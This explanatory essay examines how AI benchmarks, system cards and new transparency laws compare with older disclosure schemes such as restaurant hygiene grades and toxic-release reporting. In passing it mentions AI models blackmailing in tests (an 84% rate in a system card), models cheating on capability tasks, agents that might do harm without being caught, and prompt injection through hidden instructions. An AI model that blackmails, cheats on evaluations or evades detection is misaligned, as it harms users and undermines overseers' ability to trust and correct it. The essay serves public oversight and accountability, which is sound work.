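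OpenAI estimated in its own report that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's test, recent models had time horizons of about a work week. The gap suggests that AI will take over much less of a company's work in practice than METR's horizon would lead people to predict.

### Benchmarks that developers choose to highlight

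METR decides which tasks go into its graph, but a company announcing a model can choose among hundreds of benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement.

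This makes it hard to compare models, and it lets companies select flattering results. Suppose a company tests its own model and an equally good competitor on 40 benchmarks. Its model will come out ahead on about 20 by luck. The company can then highlight ten of those, and every number it reports will be true. Baack and colleagues left out system cards, so some of the missing comparisons may have been available there.

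Developers also described the same benchmark as testing different skills. Many popular tests of "general" knowledge or reasoning consisted mostly of science and mathematics questions. People in industry made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and people in government 0.4%. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve more to tell a story of progress than to measure it.

A benchmark can be unreliable even when a company reports it in full. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) summarizes a review of 445 benchmarks by 42 researchers, led by the University of Oxford. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but didn't clearly define them. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods when comparing models.

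As with Gray Swan's cheating rates, a small lead may be due to chance. If one model gets 84 of 100 questions right and another gets 80, the four-point difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about five points if the results are independent.

The reviewers give other examples of misleading scores. A model can solve a logic puzzle but fail the question because it put the answer in the wrong format. Another can solve a school mathematics problem but fail when the numbers change, which suggests it had memorized a pattern. Passing a medical exam doesn't show that a model could do a doctor's job, because exams cover only part of what doctors do. The reviewers recommend that designers define exactly what they want to measure, choose representative questions and report the uncertainty.

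A reporter covering a launch can ask the company which benchmarks it ran but didn't report, and how a rival's model scored on the ones it did. A customer can use the scores to pick two or three models to try, then test them on their own work, as newsrooms can with chatbots. Reporters and customers could use the error rates in Gender Shades to demand a repair, but they can't use a capability score that way because a high score doesn't identify a fault.

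### From capability to risk

A model with a longer time horizon could do more harm if it tried or if someone misused it. Estimating the risk also requires knowing who has access to the model, whether anyone would catch misbehavior or misuse in time, and whether the model is inclined to misbehave, which staged tests try to measure.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out what to examine inside an AI company. Assessors should look at incidents in which the company's models misbehaved, and ask whether training might be hiding worse problems. They should also consider whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, since faster research could leave less time to deal with these problems.

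METR has tried to answer the last question at Anthropic. It reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what it couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust but can't check the estimate. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

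A capability score is most likely to lead to action when someone has already decided what will happen at a given level, as OpenAI had for cybersecurity before it limited the release of GPT-6 Astra. Lawmakers could do the same with time horizons. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt when cheating counted as failure, but covered under either of METR's other two scoring methods. The law would have to specify how to score cheating, and whether a model is covered when only the upper end of its confidence interval is above the limit.

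## Disclosure schemes from restaurant grades to AI safety reports

Lawmakers often make companies publish figures, rather than setting a limit on an AI system's score, and leave customers, investors and reporters to react. Economists have closely studied two disclosure schemes, one for toxic pollution and one for restaurant hygiene, and still disagree about how much good either did.

### Toxic pollution and share prices

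Since the late 1980s, American manufacturing plants have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, if the amount exceeds a threshold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the amounts in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting requirement does not limit how much a plant may release.

In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied how journalists and investors reacted when the EPA released the first Toxics Release Inventory figures in June 1989. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely print journalists were to write about its releases. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out.

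The loss suggests that investors learned something new from the figures. It doesn't show how much pressure managers felt, because losing $4.1 million would alarm managers at a company worth $50 million but hardly matter at one worth $10 billion. Over a quarter of the pollution came from companies that weren't publicly held, so investors couldn't punish them by selling shares.

The EPA claims that toxic releases fell by about 43% in the scheme's first eleven years. But the plants supplied the figures themselves and were also subject to other pollution rules. Nobody had kept a record of toxic releases before the scheme, so researchers can't tell whether they were already falling. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* investigated whether disclosure itself caused the cuts at oil refineries, and noted that the existing evidence came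 mainly from share prices.

The figures may also have reached people living near the plants. Earlier research had found that the inventory didn't influence households' behavior, but Sanders found that additional data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection grade on a card. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but customers did not see the results when choosing where to eat.

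Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. They also reported that restaurants with an A began to earn about 5% more than those with a B, whereas revenue had not depended on hygiene scores before.

The third result mattered most, because scores can rise when inspectors become more generous, but a generous inspector can't keep people out of hospital. To estimate the effect on illness, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and compared foodborne illness with other digestive disorders that restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect. In simplified form, the calculation is:

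effect = (*F*ʟᴀ − *F*ᴄᴀ) − (*D*ʟᴀ − *D*ᴄᴀ)

*F* is the change in foodborne admissions, *D* is the change in other digestive admissions, and CA means California without Los Angeles. The first bracket removes statewide changes, and the second removes those specific to Los Angeles hospitals. In 1998, foodborne admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. In 61% of the debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the finding that illness had fallen.

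### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues discovered a problem with the finding while preparing a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. The original study covered illness from 1995 to 1999. When they extended the hospital data back to 1983 and added reported infections, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California just before Los Angeles introduced its grades. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. As the outbreak ended, infections fell across the region, whether or not a county had changed its restaurant rules.

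Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the rate of foodborne hospital admissions fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues also ran the original calculation as if the other southern counties had introduced restaurant grades at the same time as Los Angeles. The estimated reduction in foodborne admissions was about 24% in those counties, close to the 27% estimated for Los Angeles in their version of the data.

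In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They accepted that the fall in infections in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too, for example if a restaurant chain cleaned up all its branches. The outbreak is a better explanation, because theirs would require Orange County to have benefited more in 1998 than Los Angeles County, which introduced the grades, and because infections had started falling in both places before any restaurant displayed a grade card.

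The grades may still have prevented some illness, but the 20% figure is no longer good evidence that they did. Ho and colleagues didn't retest the other two findings, on inspection scores and revenue. The scheme seems to have had effects, but nobody has shown that it was effective, in the terms used by Fung, Weil and their co-authors, who took these grades as a model of disclosure.

### Generous inspectors and silent restaurants

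A grade also depends on who gives it. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, notes evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and of large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Diners can't tell whether an A came from a strict inspector or a lenient one. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho therefore argues for also publishing the detailed inspection data, so that outsiders can check how well a grading program works and explain the results to diners.

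Where people see a score also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a test with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, in which posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning, shown only for restaurants with poor conditions, reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received the warning became less likely to get another.

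When disclosure is voluntary, a missing disclosure is hard to interpret. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began letting restaurants choose at each inspection whether to receive a letter grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* finds that some of the best restaurants declined. Its explanation is that they felt no need to prove themselves, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants used their grades to stand out. A customer who avoided every ungraded restaurant would therefore have missed some of the cleanest kitchens.

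### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think governments should mostly stop relying on disclosure, which they call a "spectacular failure" (quoted by Ho and colleagues). They argue that most people never use a disclosure to make a decision. Each new disclosure also competes with the others for attention. Lawmakers keep adding them because a disclosure rule costs the government little and provokes less opposition than a ban.

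One reply is that a disclosure can work even if most people never read it. Few Americans looked up a factory in the Toxics Release Inventory, but reporters and investors did, and the factory's managers knew they would. A weaker reply is that disclosures can be simpler. The standard example was the Los Angeles grades, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves once called an "emblem of simplification", although they later rightly doubted the fall in illness.

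Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism therefore applies much more to long documents meant for consumers than to data that professionals use. AI developers' safety reports are mostly long documents, so their usefulness depends largely on whether professionals can act on them.

### Platform reports that count removals

Social media companies began publishing transparency reports before AI developers did. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must report how many posts they restrict, how many complaints they receive, and indicators of how often their automated moderation is wrong. They must also send the reason for each post's removal or restriction to a public database.

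The database counts decisions, so a platform that missed most illegal posts could have fewer entries than one that caught them. It doesn't include the posts themselves, so outsiders can't check whether a removal was justified. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million entries from the first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own reports. They found that a sizable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the worst.

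Regulators have punished bad reporting more readily than bad results. Under an earlier German law, Facebook reported fewer than 2,000 complaints about illegal content for the first half of 2018, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. The gap was easy to notice because the law required all three companies to report the same kind of count. Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for leaving out many complaints that users made through its ordinary reporting tool. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules on verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, but the fine did not concern X's moderation counts.

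### What system cards contain

A system card usually includes a model's benchmark scores, testers' attempts to provoke harmful behavior, and a description of the safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which contained the 84% blackmail rate, was about 120 pages long. Researchers, regulators, reporters and corporate customers all use the same document to make different decisions.

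Few journalists or members of the public will read a full AI safety report, so much of what they learn from it comes from labels and summaries. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, traces how OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, gave it a "medium" risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI had tested whether the model could change people's opinions through text and through speech. Speech was rated low risk, and text only "marginally" crossed into medium. Using medium as the overall rating was cautious, but a reader who saw only that label would not know that one of the two tests had come out low.

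Samadi also distinguishes results with and without safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives both for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Companies need the figure that matches whether their product uses Anthropic's safeguards. If a developer published only the lower rate, measured with safeguards, customers might credit the model with protection that came from the software around it. Even that rate can be too optimistic if the testers used a fixed list of attacks, because real attackers change their methods when one fails.

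Ordinary users are less satisfied with AI transparency than people who build AI products or work on AI policy. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 people in policy how well current transparency practices reflected their needs. Only 28% of users answered "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of the policy group. The researchers found many of the policy experts through personal contacts, so the last figure may not represent policymakers in general. All three groups wanted transparency mainly to ensure accuracy and privacy, which suggests that the gap exists less because users want something different than because companies design their documents for technical readers.

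### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed scoring of AI developers' openness is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its main sources of training data or the energy it used. The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

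Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models after release. They disclosed more about their evaluations, but often too little for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers couldn't rule out that a model had been trained on some of the questions.

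Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the drop from the 2024 average of 58 as a decline in transparency. Part of the drop could come from the method, because the 2025 edition changed the indicators for the first time and added companies it hadn't scored before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is too large to dismiss, but nobody can say how much of it came from harder indicators. The evidence is clearer when a company stops publishing facts it used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

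Scores also depend on whether a company cooperates. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. The three lowest scorers, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, were all among those six. The researchers may have missed information that an employee could have pointed out.

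In 2024, when the index's researchers began asking companies for reports, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. That is good evidence that a published score can lead to disclosure, but not that it makes models safer. A company could describe terrible test results in full and score well. It could do the same on *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that scored 39 models on 21 questions about documentation required by the EU's AI Act. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed to comply with the act, came first with 38 points out of 42, and the average was 26.9. A German agency could use these scores to find a well-documented model, but it would still have to read the documents to learn how the model behaves.

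The three companies at the top of the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers have lawyers and purchasing staff who can ask for documents before signing a contract, which most ChatGPT users can't do. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta also wrote their own reports but scored much lower, so cooperation with the index doesn't fully explain the top three's lead.

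### Counting missing safety results

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted how often nine leading Chinese developers published safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes the findings from a Reuters report.

| | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
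| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| All releases, 2021 to September 15, 2026 | 857 | 100% |

The remaining 13 releases apparently had some disclosure that didn't qualify as a result for a specific model.

The researchers noted that companies could have tested their models privately, but some coverage ignored this. ПРАЙМ, a Russian business news agency, gave *Reuters* (2026) a headline that translates as "Chinese AI giants are hiding the truth about safety tests". Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, went further with a headline that China had thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. According to the summary under it, nine releases had a public risk assessment before launch and the rest "didn't wait". The count doesn't support either headline. Companies can hide test results only if they ran the tests, and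 SemiAnalysis didn't know whether the other tests had taken place.

Organizations other than developers also test Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese government, has run since 2024 with companies participating. A tally of what developers publish about their own models may leave out such tests.

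The denominator also makes the 3.6% hard to interpret. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and developers often release one model in several sizes and versions. A company that published a result only for the largest of ten versions would score 10%, even if that version was the only one powerful enough to worry about. The count also goes back to 2021, before most developers anywhere published such results. The share of the past year's most capable models with published results would be more useful, with the same share for American companies as a baseline.

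The count is still a good reason to ask questions. A reporter can choose one powerful model with no published result and ask its developer whether it ran safety tests, what it found and why it published nothing. Such questions are harder for a company to avoid than a percentage for a whole country's industry. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* took this approach when DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025. It noted that the model's system card didn't mention any safety evaluations, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have done some without sharing them.

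### Guides for reporters

EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* explains how reporters can use a public database to check a company's benchmark claim in about three minutes. The reporter looks up whether anyone other than the developer has measured the score, how fully the test is documented, and whether the competing model was tested under the same conditions. The guide also recommends citing a dated version of the database, because scores change.

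The guide's most useful advice is that when a result is missing, a reporter should write that "no evaluation was reported", not that the model failed, because a blank means only that nobody reported a result. The Russian headlines broke this rule. The guide nearly breaks it too when it describes an undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made", since a blank could also be an oversight or a test that didn't apply.

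Some tools let readers vary the assumptions behind a score. The website built by Emmerson and colleagues, which grades models on large-scale risks, has a slider that sets how much a model's capability counts against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight on capability, the result is *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if capability doesn't count, about 57 if both count equally and 40 if only capability counts. A reporter who tried all three would see that the grade depends partly on a judgment about how much to fear a capable model that has behaved well in tests.

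Neither tool can supply a number that a developer has kept to itself. For that, reporters need either a leak or a law.

### What the new laws make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 and follows California's law closely. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act.

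| | Public | Officials only |
|---|---|---|
| California | The company's safety framework; for each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of risk from models used inside the company; individual reports of safety incidents |
| New York | Broadly the same as California | Reports of safety incidents, due within 72 hours |
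| EU code | Summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports, where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents |

None of the three requires every company to run the same test or publish the same rate. California requires a summary of results but lets each company decide which assessments to make, so two companies could both comply and still publish figures that can't be compared. Emmerson and colleagues similarly criticize the AI Act for listing broad risks to assess without specifying which tests would provide meaningful evidence about them. California also lets companies remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

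The laws are also narrow. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It therefore does not cover how often a chatbot invents facts or how it replies to most people in crisis, though the state has passed a separate law on crisis replies. SB 53 also applies only above a certain amount of computing, so an equally capable model trained with less may be exempt.

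Officials in California will get a count of safety incidents, and from 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary of them, anonymized and combined across companies. This protects companies that report honestly, but customers can't use the summary to avoid the company with the most incidents.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as US and EU rules came closer, and the approaching deadlines seem to have prompted this. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Companies can also change a published framework without notice, and *Silent Revision* (2026) is about measuring such changes. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish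 the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so reporters have both the new text and the justification to check.

Congress is considering broader rules. Two members of the House introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. Hashim's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the bill would require all frontier developers to produce transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Larger developers would also need an annual independent audit of their compliance. The audit would show whether a company followed its own framework, without assessing the framework's quality.

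The federal government's existing arrangement is less transparent. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or whether a poor result would delay a launch.

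### Which conditions AI reports meet

The older schemes differ from AI system cards in ways that affect who can use them.

| | Restaurant grades | Toxics Release Inventory | AI system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | County inspectors | The factory | Mostly the developer |
| Same measure for every company | Yes | Yes, pounds of each chemical | No |
| Where users see it | On the door or window | In a database or the news | In a long document or the news |
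| Who can easily respond | Diners | Reporters and investors | Business customers and reporters |

System cards do best on the last step of the action cycle, in which the company notices a reaction and responds. A developer can retrain a model or add a safeguard within months, and it often has the test results before anyone else. Many customers can also switch to a competing model, whereas someone living beside a factory would have to move.

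AI safety reports are weakest as a basis for comparison. A diner can understand an A without reading the inspector's notes because the restaurant next door has a grade from the same inspectors. If Anthropic reports a prompt injection rate from its own tests and OpenAI reports one from different tests, a customer can't tell which model is safer, even if both companies measured carefully. Companies in the Toxics Release Inventory also measured their own pollution, but they all had to report it in pounds, so a journalist could quickly rank them.

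Almost nobody opens a system card while deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer, but business customers can ask for figures before they sign a contract. In that respect, AI reports are closer to the Toxics Release Inventory than to restaurant grades, and they are more likely to have an effect through a few informed readers than through the general public.

It may be impossible to tell whether AI safety reports have worked. Los Angeles had years of illness data from before its restaurant grades, and economists still took about 15 years to find the outbreak that undermined the main result. California began collecting reports of AI safety incidents on the day its law took effect, so it has no earlier count to compare them with. If the number rises in 2027, companies may have become less safe, reported more honestly, or just released more models.
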